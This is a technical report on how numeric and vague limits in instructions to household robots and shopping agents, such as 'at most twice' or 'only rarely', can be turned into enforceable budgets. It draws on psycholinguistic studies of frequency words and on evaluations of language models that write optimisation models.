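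In the order "running shoes for under $100 by Friday, nothing too flashy", the price and the deadline can become values that a program compares with the shop's offer. "Nothing too flashy" stays in words, so the agent has to judge whether a pair of shoes complies. A mandate can therefore fix the budget while leaving much of the order open to interpretation.

Even the numerical part may be incomplete. The user may not have considered whether $100 includes delivery. A cap on one purchase also doesn't limit weekly spending, so enforcing a weekly limit still requires a program that adds up purchases across mandates.

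A signature is good evidence that the user approved a number, but weaker evidence that they chose it. If someone asks for "something cheap" and the agent drafts a mandate for $80, the user may sign it without much thought. The $80 is still the agent's guess, but anyone who reads the mandate later will take it for the user's decision. Leaving the amount blank for the user to fill in would avoid this, though the user would have to type a little more.

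### Careless answers, unforeseen cases and too many questions

An owner who sets a limit on crossings only has to count to two or three, which is far easier than imagining a risk of 0.04 per cent. This weakens the objection that people are bad with numbers, which rests on drug trials where at least half of the readers in each trial that reported accuracy gave the wrong probability after seeing the right one. People also seem to like numbers. Büchter and colleagues found that readers were more satisfied with numerical leaflets, by about half a point on a six-point scale. Those readers only received numbers, though, and people may be less happy to produce them.

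A program can catch some careless answers by comparing them with past behaviour. If the robot crossed 11 times yesterday and the owner enters a limit of 2, the program can warn that this would have blocked nine of those crossings. If a shopper who usually spends about $50 a week enters a cap of $500, the program can prompt them to confirm the extra zero. Neither check would catch a 4 typed in place of a 2.

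People also can't foresee every case. An owner who sets a limit of two crossings has probably not thought about a flat battery or a spill that splits the house in half. Budescu and colleagues recommend matching the precision of a statement to that of the evidence behind it, and an owner could follow the same principle by stating two numbers. The robot might cross twice freely, ask before a third or fourth crossing, and never make a fifth. This keeps a firm limit and lets the owner decide the unusual cases, but the owner has to be available.

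That would mean more questions, and people who get too many start to approve them without reading. In the rule for asking, this fatigue raises $c$ and lowers the chance of a correct answer, so each unnecessary question makes later ones less useful. The best remedy is to remember the answers. Budescu and colleagues found that interpretations of a term differed widely between readers, but that each reader's interpretation stayed stable across sentences. A robot that has learned what its owner means by "rarely" could therefore reuse the number instead of asking again.

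A system should be careful about reusing an owner's number for a different danger. In the English survey, people gave lower numbers for the same word when it described a seizure or difficulty breathing than when it described a headache or nausea. An owner who accepts two crossings of a wet floor a day as "rarely" may want a much lower number for "rarely leave the stove on".

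## Are limits that name a number read correctly?

In "Cross the wet floor at most twice", the owner has already chosen the number, so nobody has to learn it from examples, judge it in the moment or ask for it. But a system can copy the number correctly and still misread the limit, because it also has to work out the comparison, the event, the window and who shares the budget. If language models reliably turned such limits into budgets, the four views would differ only on words like "rarely".

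### Six ways to allow two crossings

| Wording | Intended budget | Easy mistake | Budget after the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cross at most twice" | 2 | writing < 2 instead of ≤ 2 | 1 |
| "Cross fewer than three times" | 2 | copying the 3 into the budget | 3 |
| "Cross up to two times" | 2 | stopping short of the second crossing | 1 |
| "Cross only twice" | 2 | treating 2 as a target | 2, with both crossings required |
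| "You may cross twice" | 2 | reading "twice" as "twice or more" | none |
| "A third crossing will damage the floor" | 2 | copying the 3 into the budget | 3 |

"You may cross twice" has no comparison word, so the upper limit depends on what the listener infers. *At Least et al* (Geurts and Nouwen, 2007) studies phrases such as "at most" and "fewer than", and describes a common account of bare numbers. On this account, "four girls danced" literally means that at least four did, and listeners infer that a fifth didn't because the speaker would have mentioned her. Geurts and Nouwen favour a different account. Either way, an owner who wants a firm limit should add "at most".

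Off-by-one errors also arise in the program that checks the limit. "At most 2" describes the tally after a crossing, but a program usually checks the tally beforehand. If a programmer copies the owner's words and allows a crossing whenever the tally is at most 2, the robot can cross a third time. The check should allow a crossing only when the tally is below 2.

"Fewer than three" means "at most two" only for things that come in whole units. A robot told to use "less than three litres" of water can use 2.9. Sometimes the text doesn't make clear whether a quantity has to be whole. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) notes that some standard test problems are ambiguous in this way to both models and human experts, and it accepts either answer when scoring them.

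### What "may" and "must" do to a limit

Geurts and Nouwen argued that "at most two" and "fewer than three" differ in meaning, though linguists had long treated them as two ways of writing the same inequality. On their analysis, "fewer than three" only rules out three or more, while "at most two" rules out more than two and also conveys that two is possible.

They tested this on small groups of native Dutch speakers, who read in Dutch that Beryl had three sherries and judged what followed. Of 29 people, 92 per cent agreed that Beryl had fewer than five sherries. But 78 per cent of a group of 41 rejected the conclusion that Beryl had at most four, although three is no more than four. Geurts and Nouwen think this is because "at most four" leaves open the possibility of four, which conflicts with what the reader already knows. About a fifth of the group accepted the conclusion.

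Other linguists accept that the phrases differ but disagree about why. Yabushita, in *Partition Semantics of At Least & At Most*, attributes the sense of possibility to words such as "may" elsewhere in the sentence, or to unspoken equivalents. Cohen and Krifka (2011), in *Superlative Quantifiers as Modifiers of Meta-Speech Acts*, treat the phrases as modifying speech acts, such as assertions.

The difference affects a budget when the limit also contains "may" or "must". The first three rows below apply Geurts and Nouwen's analysis to the robot, and the last extends it to a combination they don't discuss.

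| Order | Reading that sets a budget of 2 | Other reading |
|---|---|---|
| "You may cross at most twice" | two crossings are allowed and a third is not | the speaker is unsure of the rule: two may be allowed, and more certainly are not |
| "You may cross fewer than three times" | three or more crossings are forbidden | zero, one or two crossings are allowed, and nothing forbids more |
| "You must cross at most twice" | none | two crossings may be compulsory, and certainly no more than two are |
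| "You must cross fewer than three times" | the total must stay below three | no one requires three or more crossings |

The second row matters most for a machine because one of its readings sets no limit. Geurts and Nouwen admit that this reading may seem far-fetched outside certain drinking games, but it can also arise in a household. If a robot normally has to mop every floor three times, an owner who says "you may mop this one fewer than three times" is probably relaxing a minimum. A program that looks only for "fewer than" and a number would forbid a third pass that the owner would have been happy with.

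The third row is less convincing. Rules often use "must" with "at most" to set a ceiling, as in "entries must contain at most 100 words", and few readers would think this describes how many words are compulsory. An owner can avoid the problem by saying "do not cross more than twice".

### Limits whose number has to be calculated

Some exact limits include the numbers needed to calculate a budget but not the budget itself. Under one limit that Dong and colleagues wrote for their grid, an agent has 10 health points, loses 3 each time it touches lava, and must not die. Three touches leave it with 1 point and a fourth would kill it, so the budget is three touches.

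Dividing 10 by 3 and rounding down also gives 3, but that method fails when the division is exact. With 9 points, three touches would leave the agent with none. If the agent dies at zero, the largest safe number of touches $n$ is

$$n=\left\lceil \frac{h}{k}\right\rceil-1,$$

where $h$ is the starting health, $k$ is the loss per touch, and the brackets mean rounding up. For 10 points this gives 4 − 1 = 3, and for 9 points it gives 3 − 1 = 2. A system that learned to divide and round down would be right on Dong and colleagues' example and wrong by one on the second.

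Another of their limits has two hazards. The agent again has 10 points, and loses 3 on water and 2 on lava. If $w$ and $l$ are the numbers of steps on each, it survives as long as

$$3w+2l\le 9 .$$

The agent can therefore take three steps on water, four on lava, or one on water and three on lava. No single step count works as the limit, because a budget of three steps would forbid a safe fourth step on lava, and a budget of four would allow a fatal fourth step on water. The system has to give steps on water and steps on lava different costs and set the budget at 9 points.

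A third limit starts the agent at 25 points, subtracts 3 for each step on grass and 2 for each on lava, and adds 1 for each on water. The order of steps matters here. Nine steps on grass and five on water add up to a net loss of 22, less than the starting 25, but an agent that takes all the grass steps first dies on the ninth. Visiting the water first would help only if health can rise above 25, which the limit doesn't specify. The standard model from the start of this report doesn't cover this case directly, because its costs are never negative and it checks only the total.

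Dong and colleagues show one run of their model on a similar limit, in which the agent has 20 points and loses 3 on lava and 2 on grass. The model assigned higher costs to the later lava steps than to the earlier grass steps, which they take as a sign that it accounted for the different losses. But it also raised its costs as the agent came closer to dying, so a later step would have received a higher cost anyway. Comparing lava and grass at the same level of health would be a better test.

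### One step on lava, under two kinds of rule

Yang and colleagues put two HazardWorld examples with almost the same effect in different categories. They list "You can get in lava, but only once" as a budget and "Avoid lava since you can only walk on it once", followed by a warning that the lava will hurt after that, as a sequential limit.

A budget rule and a sequential rule can both allow one step on lava. Under the budget rule, every step costs 1 and the budget is 1. Under the sequential rule, the first step is free but makes lava dangerous, so each later step costs 1 and the budget is 0. A system that mixes the two might correctly read "once" as 1 and set the budget to 1, but also make the first step free because the limit is sequential. Each setting is correct within its own rule, but together they let the agent step on lava twice.

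Another sequential example reads "Do not touch the water or water will become risky." The worker who wrote it had presumably learned that touching water makes it dangerous, so the first touch would be allowed. But the sentence forbids even that touch. A model trained on such pairs would learn a budget one higher than most readers would infer.

### Numeracy and what remains of it

An early, more basic doubt was whether language models represented the size of numbers accurately. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace et al., 2019) examined the embeddings that models of the time used for words. Some standard embeddings recorded the size of numbers up to 1,000 accurately. BERT, which splits long words and numbers into pieces, was less exact. If a model receives 1250 as "12" and "50", it has to learn from context that the pieces form one quantity. This problem could have affected a budget of $1,250,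 but was never likely to affect a limit such as "at most twice".

More recent evidence comes from a task close to setting a budget, in which a language model turns a business problem described in words into an optimisation model. An optimisation model lists the quantities to choose, something to maximise or minimise, and the constraints on the choices. For example, "no more than 40 hours of labour" should become a sum of hours followed by "≤ 40". A solver program then finds the best plan. The problems in NL4Opt, an early competition dataset, are fairly simple, and those in its successors are longer and harder.

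Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, built a system that looks for errors in such models and repairs them. On six sets of problems, GPT-5.6 Sol got 51.2 per cent right when it wrote the model and its code without examples or outside help. Each problem combines several requirements, and one error can make the whole answer wrong, so it didn't necessarily misread half of the individual limits. Wording and length also affect accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheaper model, solved 73.6 per cent of the problems in a set of mostly textbook exercises and 23.5 per cent in a set with longer texts and more complex constraints.

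The system sorts the errors it finds into 24 kinds. The table covers eight ways of producing the optimisation models. Four prompt a general model, and four use smaller models trained for the task. The percentages are shares of the errors found, not of the problems attempted.

| Kind of error | Prompted systems (688 errors) | Specially trained models (950 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| A stated number is wrong or missing | 0.3% | 0% |
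| Wrong unit or period | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Wrong bound, threshold or strictness (< for ≤) | 7.0% | 6.6% |
| Required constraint missing | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| Constraint covers the wrong items or adds up the wrong range | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Faulty algebra, or a number in the wrong role | 7.8% | 12.9% |

Only 2 of the 1,638 errors were wrong or missing values. The models copied "40" far more reliably than they identified what it applied to. A language model sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a few misclassified errors could not explain a gap this large.

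Arithmetic on the copied numbers can still go wrong. In one problem about pet food, the profit on the first product was its price of $2.80 minus costs of $0.25, $0.40 and $1.50, or $0.65. The generated model had the right expression but the wrong result, $1.15. A shopping agent could make the same mistake when subtracting delivery charges from a $50 budget, although ordinary code can do such sums reliably.

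### Reversed and missing bounds

A reversed inequality is more serious than an off-by-one error because it confuses a maximum with a minimum. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the text requires $5B\ge 2A$, where $A$ and $B$ are amounts of two products. If $A$ is 10, then $B$ must be at least 4. The generated model had $5B\le 2A$, which caps $B$ at 4. The code contained the same reversal, so checking it against the formula would not have caught the error.

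*OptArgus* (2026), a system for finding such errors, has separate categories for reversed inequalities and for swapped upper and lower bounds. Wu and colleagues have no separate category for reversals, which could count as wrong bounds, wrong ratios or wrong comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol, their categories for bounds, comparisons, shares and ratios together account for only 6 of 200 errors. That count covers only outputs that the repair system had failed to fix, so it leaves out errors that were easy to repair, and reversed signs may often be easy to repair. It is therefore unknown how often current models reverse a limit such as "at most twice", though nothing in these results suggests that it is common.

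Some reversals happen after the model has understood the text. *DualSchool* (2025) asked language models to convert an optimisation problem into its dual, a related problem in which each limit becomes a variable. In answers that were almost correct, the models often reversed every bound on the variables. They also overlooked a default in a popular programming library, which assumes that a new variable can't be negative. When a model tried to write "0 or less" without changing that default, the result was "exactly 0". Either error would change the limit that a machine enforces, even if the model had read the text correctly.

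Missing constraints are a more persistent problem. In *ORThought* (2025), a study of logistics problems, constraints were the most error-prone part of the models under all three methods compared. The methods also left out required elements at similar rates. *SemOPT* (2026), which searches for and corrects errors in meaning, still gave 40 wrong answers on three sets of problems. The paper traces 28 of these to the mathematical model, and 15 of the 28 to its constraints. It suggests that constraints are hard because a problem's text often leaves requirements implicit.

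Scores based on the final answer can hide missing constraints. In a sample problem from *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective*, a broker must invest $100,000 for the highest annual income, with no more than three stocks, no more than 40 per cent in any one stock, and at least $10,000 in an oil stock. Only three stocks are available, one of them in oil. The best plan puts about $40,000 into pharmaceuticals, $40,000 into oil and $20,000 into cars, so leaving out the three-stock limit and the oil minimum would not change the answer.

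A model could leave out two of the three conditions and still find this plan. The limit of three stocks has no effect when there are only three to choose from, and oil pays well enough that the plan would put $40,000 into it even without a minimum. The model's answer would match the answer key, but the missing minimum would matter if oil paid less. Similarly, a robot that is missing its limit of two crossings would still stay within that limit on any day when it needs only one.

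Having a language model check its own work doesn't reliably help. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check and repair the optimisation models it had written. It fixed 7.9 per cent of the wrong ones but broke 6.6 per cent of the right ones, so the score rose only from 51.2 to 51.7 per cent. Their system uses the same language model but requires it to cite a passage in the problem for each proposed change, restricts what it may edit, and checks the result. This raised the score to 65.7 per cent without breaking any correct models.

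### When the number is somewhere else

Owners don't always put the number in the sentence. "Don't spend more than we have left for groceries" is an exact limit, but the agent has to find the figures elsewhere and combine them. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by taking existing optimisation problems and moving the numbers into separate tables. Depending on the version, the model had to calculate a required number from others, such as profit from revenue and expenses, or forecast it from past values.

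None of the ten language models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, averaged above 0.77 in any version, on a scale where 1 means that every plan had the right value. The score gives partial credit for values close to the right one, so 0.77 doesn't mean that 77 per cent of the answers were correct. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

Irrelevant data did little harm at first, but performance fell when Liu and colleagues added figures that resembled the right ones. In the versions that required a calculation, references to something the code had never defined rose from 36.3 to 47.6 per cent of errors. A grocery agent faces similar distractions if its records list last month's budget, this month's budget and the amount already spent under similar names.

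They observed that when a model had to add several components to get a total, it sometimes wrote a separate false constraint for each component instead. An agent with a $50 budget for food and cleaning products together might similarly set one limit for food and another for cleaning products. It could spend $100 if each limit were $50. Splitting the $50 equally would prevent it from buying $30 of food even when it needs no cleaning products. Models also added unnecessary constraints after calculating the total correctly, so correct arithmetic didn't guarantee a correct limit.

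### "Each" or "in total"

More errors occur in the items a constraint covers than in its numbers, which matches a common ambiguity in household orders. Suppose three robots share a house with two wet patches, and the owner says on Monday that "the robots may cross the wet floor at most twice this week", meaning the five working days. The following readings all keep the number 2.

| What "at most twice" applies to | Crossings allowed in the week |
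|---|---|
| All robots, patches and days together | 2 |
| Each patch | 4 |
| Each robot | 6 |
| Each robot on each patch | 12 |
| Each robot on each patch every day | 60 |

"This week" makes the last reading wrong, but a system that resets its tally every night would enforce it all the same. Let $n_{r,p,d}$ be the number of times robot $r$ crosses patch $p$ on day $d$. The first reading is a single constraint on a sum,

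$$\sum_{r}\sum_{p}\sum_{d} n_{r,p,d}\le 2,$$

and the last is a set of 30 separate constraints,

$$n_{r,p,d}\le 2\quad\text{for every } r,\ p \text{ and } d .$$

The number and the comparison sign are identical in both, so a reviewer who checks only those would approve either one.

In the broker's problem, "any one stock" makes clear that the 40 per cent limit applies to each stock separately. A model that applied it to all the stocks together would invest $40,000 and leave $60,000 idle, which anyone reading the plan would notice. People would also notice if robots shared two crossings when the owner meant two each, because the robots would stop early. The opposite mistake, giving each robot two crossings when the owner meant two in total, is harder to spot because the robots keep working and each one's count stays within its limit.

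Errors in the time window are rare in Wu and colleagues' results, but they are probably harder to avoid outside written problems. A typical exercise gives capacity, demand and costs all per week, so a model can hardly choose the wrong period. Everyday instructions such as "at most twice" often leave the period out.

A score on the event's optimisation problems also can't show whether a model would notice an ambiguous limit, because the problems rarely include a word as ambiguous as "crossing". They usually name what they count, such as hours, units or warehouses, and the main risk is attaching a number to the wrong one, for example giving one product the profit of another.

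Four short test cases can distinguish most of these readings before the robots start work, and the owner can spot wrong answers without reading a formula. With a limit of two, the owner can check whether the program allows a third crossing by the same robot, by a different robot, on the other patch, or on the following day. A total of two for the week forbids all four. A limit of two for each robot allows only the crossing by a different robot.

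## Do words such as "rarely" and "a few" stand for a number among people?

If an owner has no number in mind for "only rarely", nobody can say whether a budget of 2 is a misreading. Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on such words since the 1960s. Group averages are fairly steady, but individuals disagree a great deal.

### The numbers people give for "rarely", "sometimes" and "often"

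Bocklisch, Bocklisch and Krems (2011), in *Sometimes, often, and always*, asked German students to think about their course workload and then write down how many tasks out of 100 each of 11 frequency expressions typically stood for, along with the lowest and highest numbers it could stand for. The paper translates the German word *selten* as "infrequently", but it is also the usual word for "rarely". Its typical value averaged 18.5 among the 85 students whose answers were used, compared with 33.1 for "sometimes" and 69.7 for "often".

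English speakers give a lower figure for "rarely", at least when the subject is health. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, pooled seven studies in which members of the public put a number on "rare" or "rarely". The average was 10 per cent.

The table applies these figures to a robot that has 10 or 1,000 chances to cross a wet floor. For the German words, the brackets show one standard deviation either side of the average, which would cover about two-thirds of the students if their answers followed a bell curve. For the English word, the brackets show the lowest and highest study averages.

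| Word | Share of chances | Crossings in 10 chances | Crossings in 1,000 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rare" or "rarely" (English, health) | 10% (7–21%) | 1.0 (0.7–2.1) | 100 (70–210) |
| *Selten*, "rarely" (German, coursework) | 18.5% (12–25%) | 1.9 (1.2–2.5) | 185 (122–249) |
| "Sometimes" (German, coursework) | 33.1% (22–44%) | 3.3 (2.2–4.4) | 331 (222–441) |
| "Often" (German, coursework) | 69.7% (57–83%) | 7.0 (5.7–8.3) | 697 (568–826) |

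The two figures for "rarely" differ by about one crossing over 10 chances, which few owners would notice, but by 85 over 1,000. Individuals differ far more than the averages do. In the four health studies that reported individual answers, people's figures for "rare" ranged from 0 to 80 per cent, which for the robot would mean between 0 and 800 crossings in 1,000 chances.

These typical values are also the wrong numbers to use directly as budgets, because a budget is an upper limit and a typical value lies in the middle of the range a word covers. Someone who thinks of "rarely" as typically 18 times in 100 may still accept the word for 25, so a robot with a budget of 18 would stop too early.

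A British survey measured similar words as counts, which are closer to what a robot needs. In *The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*, Peasgood, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,377 people how many times in the last seven days an answer such as "often" referred to. The median was 2 for "only occasionally", 3 or 4 for "sometimes", and 5 or 5.5 for "often". Five days in seven is 71 per cent, very close to the German students' figure for "often". "Sometimes" was higher than among the German students, at 43 to 57 per cent of days. When people placed the phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, they put "only occasionally" below "occasionally" for all three topics in the survey. The "only" in "only rarely" may therefore tighten the limit slightly, though the survey didn't include that phrase.

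### Averages that hold across studies

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) makes the best case for a correct number. Mosteller and Youtz collected the average values of 52 expressions from 20 studies of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly across the studies, despite differences in questions, instructions and contexts. The main exception was "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. They also reviewed evidence that meanings had stayed stable over 20 years and that translation had only mild effects. They thought the averages were steady enough to base official definitions on.

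They also found that adding "very" roughly halves an expression's distance from the nearer end of the scale, so if "rarely" means 10 per cent, "very rarely" should mean about 5. The pooled averages of Andreadis and colleagues provide a rough check. "Likely" averaged 72 per cent in their review, so the rule predicts 86 for "very likely", close to the actual 84. But "common" averaged 59, so the rule predicts 79 for "very common", and the actual figure was only 60. Different studies contributed to the figures for each word, which may explain part of this error. Even so, a program that relied on the rule would sometimes be far off.

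An average can be steady even when individuals disagree widely. As with the ambiguous "twice", it can also be a number that nobody means. It helps a manufacturer choose one default for thousands of households, but it is a much weaker guide to what one owner means.

### How the event changes the number

How often "frequent" means depends on what it describes. Pepper and Prytulak examined such context effects in their 1974 paper *Sometimes Frequently Means Seldom*. For example, "frequent" earthquakes happen less often than "frequent" buses.

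In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986) tested whether the number people give to such a word depends on the base rate, meaning how often the event happens in general. In one experiment, professional weather forecasters interpreted statements about medical cases. In another, students read pairs of forecasts that differed only in how common the event was. The more common the event, the higher the number people gave to words such as "usually" and "possible". The students' answers looked like some kind of average of the word's own meaning and the base rate. With equal weights, for example, a word that means 70 per cent by itself would be read as 40 per cent for an event that happens 10 per cent of the time.

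The numbers people gave for low words such as "rarely" changed much less. This helps with limits on machines, because those limits mostly use low words. *When "sometimes" means "often"* (2024) reports that people read the same adverb as a higher number when the behaviour fits a stereotype of the person described, and that this effect is also weaker for low-frequency adverbs than for high-frequency ones.

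The value people give a phrase still depends somewhat on its subject. In the survey by Peasgood and colleagues, people gave every phrase a lower value when it described feeling lonely than when it described feeling happy or being able to do what they wanted. The subject explained more of the variation than people's age or whether English was their first language did.

The evidence on danger is less consistent. Andreadis and colleagues found that people's estimates for a "rare" event averaged 10.1 per cent when it was severe and 14.1 per cent when it was mild, but each average came from only three studies and the margins of error overlap. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments with the opposite result. When researchers kept the base rate the same, people took probability words to mean a higher chance for the more serious event. For example, "possible"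 suggested a higher chance of deafness than of insomnia, though the two were equally common. Base rates could reconcile these findings, because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones, which would lower the estimates for severe events in studies that didn't control for base rates.

### People apply different thresholds

Differences in context can't explain all the disagreement, because people also disagree when there is no context. *Most quantifiers have many meanings* (Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues, 2024) removed context by using invented words. Participants read a sentence such as "Few of the gleerbs are fizzda", then a second such as "20% of the gleerbs are fizzda", and judged whether the first was true. Each of the 71 native English speakers in the final sample judged 50 statements for each of five expressions: "few", "many", "most", "fewer than half" and "more than half".

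The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers. For "few", the probability that a person answers "true" when the percentage is $p$ is

$$P(\text{true})=\gamma+\frac{1-2\gamma}{1+e^{(p-\theta)/\alpha}} .$$

Here $\theta$ is the person's threshold, the percentage at which they are equally likely to answer "true" or "false". The vagueness $\alpha$ determines how gradually the answers change around the threshold, and $\gamma$ is the chance of a slip, such as pressing the wrong key.

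The average values for "few" were $\theta=39.7$, $\alpha=1.6$ and $\gamma=0.062$. Suppose a robot crosses the wet floor on 38 of its 100 trips. The exponent is $(38-39.7)/1.6=-1.06$, and the formula gives a probability of 0.71 that someone with these values would agree that the robot crossed the floor on "few" of its trips. The probability is 0.94 at 30 trips and 0.09 at 45, so the likely answer changes from yes to no within 15 trips.

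A threshold near 40 per cent is surprisingly high and would be a poor budget for a wet floor. Because the words were invented, people had no idea how many gleerbs to expect, so they may have taken "few" to mean little more than "clearly under half".

People differed from each other in their thresholds much more than they wavered in their own answers. For "few", the standard deviation between people was 7.3 percentage points, while an average person's answers changed mostly within a few points of the threshold. For "more than half", the standard deviation was only 1.2 points, so participants could do the task accurately when a word had an exact meaning. Ramotowska and colleagues caution that their model may not have separated vagueness from mistakes well, so individual thresholds may be less sharp than they look.

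They also sorted the participants into four groups by threshold.

| Group | People | "Few" applies below | "Many" applies above | "Most" applies above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 34.5% | 21.5% | 55.9% |
| 2 | 10 | 36.5% | 53.7% | 62.1% |
| 3 | 25 | 36.2% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 30 | 44.6% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

People in group 1 count 30 per cent as both "few" and "many", while those in group 2 count 45 per cent as neither. The groups are small and the researchers treat them as exploratory, but the differences would matter if the owner told the robot "don't make many crossings". Someone in group 1 would object once the robot crossed on more than about a fifth of its trips, while someone in group 2 would tolerate more than half.

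### A count, a proportion, or fewer than expected

"Few" can mean a small number, which stays the same however many trips the robot makes, or a small share, which allows more crossings as the robot makes more trips. Ramotowska and colleagues wrote "few of the" to force the "small share" reading.

Quantity words tend to refer to counts when they describe pictures, because a picture usually contains no larger group to take a share of. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) asked 203 people to rate sentences such as "There are a few apples in the image" for photographs containing between 2 and 100 objects. As the number of objects went up, ratings fell for "few" and "a few" and rose for "many" and "a lot of". The number of objects affected the ratings far more than their size did.

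Those ratings fell at almost the same rate for "few" and "a few", but the two are not interchangeable in an instruction. Wong and colleagues cite earlier research in which "a few people were at the party" drew attention to the people who came, and "few people were at the party" to those who stayed away. Similarly, "make a few crossings" sounds like a request to cross, while "make few crossings" sounds like a limit.

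A third possibility is that "few" means fewer than expected. The same threshold could then produce different numbers in different settings. Pogue, Jalabi and Le Corre (2012), in *Why is A Few Sometimes A Lot?*, start from the observation that the quantity meant by "a few" depends on context. *How many manys?* develops the idea for "many" and finds that one fixed threshold on people's expectations could cover both counts and proportions, although models with separate thresholds or separate meanings may fit slightly better. For "few", the rule can take the form

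$$\text{"few" applies to } n \quad\text{if}\quad P(X\le n)\le\theta ,$$

where $X$ is the number of crossings that the listener would expect on an ordinary day and $\theta$ is a fixed probability, such as 0.1.

Suppose that crossings in a large house average ten a day and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that happen independently. There is a 7 per cent chance of five or fewer crossings and a 13 per cent chance of six or fewer, so "few" means at most five. In a small house averaging four a day, the chance of one or fewer is 9 per cent and of two or fewer 24 per cent, so "few" means at most one. The same word and the same threshold give a number five times higher in the large house than in the small one.

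A program using this rule would have to take into account what the owner expects as well as what they said. If an owner thinks the robot crosses four times a day but it actually crosses ten, a program that relied on its own records would set a much looser limit than the owner intended.

Even with the right expectations, the threshold remains uncertain. Emerson (2020), in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them*, treats a vague word as a probability distribution over exact words. If an owner's "few" is equally likely to mean at most 1, 2, 3 or 4 crossings, a second crossing has a 75 per cent chance of being acceptable and a fourth has a 25 per cent chance.

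### Why the speaker chose that word

Listeners also draw inferences from what the speaker could have said instead. For example, "sometimes" suggests "not usually" and "not always", even though it is strictly true of things that always happen. Alstott studies this inference in *Scalar implicature in adverbial vs. nominal quantifiers*.

The same reasoning gives "rarely" a lower end. A robot that never crosses the wet floor would comply with "cross only rarely", but an owner who wanted no crossings would normally have said "never". Suppose a listener starts out thinking that the owner is equally likely to want a limit of 0, 1, 2 or 3. Owners who want 0 say "never" nine times in ten and "rarely" otherwise, and all the others say "rarely". After hearing "rarely", the listener should give a limit of 0 a probability of

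$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+1+1+1}\approx 0.03 ,$$

down from 0.25. The owner's choice of word is therefore evidence that some crossings are acceptable, and a robot that reads "rarely" as a ban for safety's sake has probably misread it.

If listeners reason in this way, changing the other words available should change the numbers. The evidence is mixed. Peasgood and colleagues gave some people a list in which "sometimes" came just above "only occasionally", and others a list in which it came just above "occasionally". When the subject was happiness, the median for "sometimes" was 3 times a week with the first list and 4 with the second, as the theory would predict. The medians did not differ for loneliness. For activities they differed in the opposite direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a second study with 109 people, Bocklisch and colleagues found that interpretations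 stayed the same whether people saw 5 expressions or 11.

### The order of the words is steadier than their values

People who disagree about the numbers still mostly rank the words in the same order. In the experiment with invented words, 65 of the 71 participants belonged to groups whose average threshold for "few" was lower than their average for "many". Nobody had a higher threshold for "many" than for "most".

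Bocklisch (2019), in *Different or the Same?*, repeated the German study with 133 people, mostly students at the same university. The average values moved by at most 8.7 points, with "frequently" moving the most. But "occasionally" and "sometimes" overlapped too much to count as different, and so did "almost never" and *selten*, though they had been clearly distinct in the first study. Merging the overlapping expressions left seven levels instead of 11.

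People can often guess a missing quantifier's rough size from the surrounding text. Pezzelle, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues (*Some of Them Can be Guessed!*, 2018) removed a quantifier from the start of a sentence and asked people to choose the missing word from nine options. With one sentence of context on either side, people agreed on the right word in 26 per cent of cases, but their mistakes were usually words of similar size. Pezzelle and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people keep quantifiers on an ordered mental scale. The pattern was weaker for "few" than for the other words. In the 32 tabulated cases where "few" was the missing word, people chose "many", "most" or "all" 10 times.

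A shared order is enough to catch some errors even when no correct number is known. If a program gives "rarely" a larger budget than "sometimes" for the same owner, floor and period, at least one of the budgets is wrong. The check only works within one household. Individual estimates ran from 0 to 80 per cent for "rare" and from 10 to 100 for "common", so one person's "rarely" can be more than another person's "often". The check also misses many errors, since budgets of 1 crossing for "rarely" and 3 for "sometimes" would pass, and so would budgets of 50 and 90.

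According to research that Wong and colleagues cite, vague quantifiers cause surprisingly little misunderstanding in everyday conversation. People talking face to face can notice a puzzled look and explain themselves, or they may not need the exact number. A counter that blocks the third crossing needs an exact number and cannot detect or clear up a misunderstanding.

### Nobody in these studies was giving an order

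The participants in these experiments interpreted descriptions of symptoms, coursework, forecasts or pictures, so none of the experiments measured what people mean by such a word in a command. In their literature search, Andreadis and colleagues also found studies on medication instructions, which are closer to commands, but they left those out of their analysis.

There are good reasons to expect people to use these words differently in commands than in descriptions. A listener who hears a description tries to estimate how often something already happens. In a command, the speaker uses the word to indicate how much they will tolerate, and the frequency depends on what the listener does next. An owner might call three slips a year "rare" when describing the robot's record, but still object to a single one after telling it to slip "only rarely".

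Base rates may also work differently in limits than in descriptions. When someone describes how often a robot crosses the wet floor, it makes sense to take the usual number of crossings into account. But an owner who says "cross only rarely" to a robot that crosses 40 times a day probably thinks 40 is too many. If the robot averaged the word's meaning with its own past behaviour, as the students in Wallsten and colleagues' second experiment seemed to do with base rates, it would set its budget too high. The more often it had crossed before, the looser its limit would be.

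## What numbers do language models give to vague words?

Language models learned vague words such as "rarely" from text that people wrote, and in experiments recent models usually put these words in the same order as people do. But the numbers they give often differ from people's, and can change with details that have nothing to do with the limit. If a model's numbers matched people's, it could turn "cross the wet floor only rarely" into a sensible budget without asking the owner.

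Earlier models couldn't match the words even to rough probabilities. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) tested whether a model would prefer a sentence with a suitable probability word to one with an unsuitable one. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, while two human readers got roughly 90 to 97 per cent right. RoBERTa, another early model, reached 84 to 98 per cent, but only after training on similar examples.

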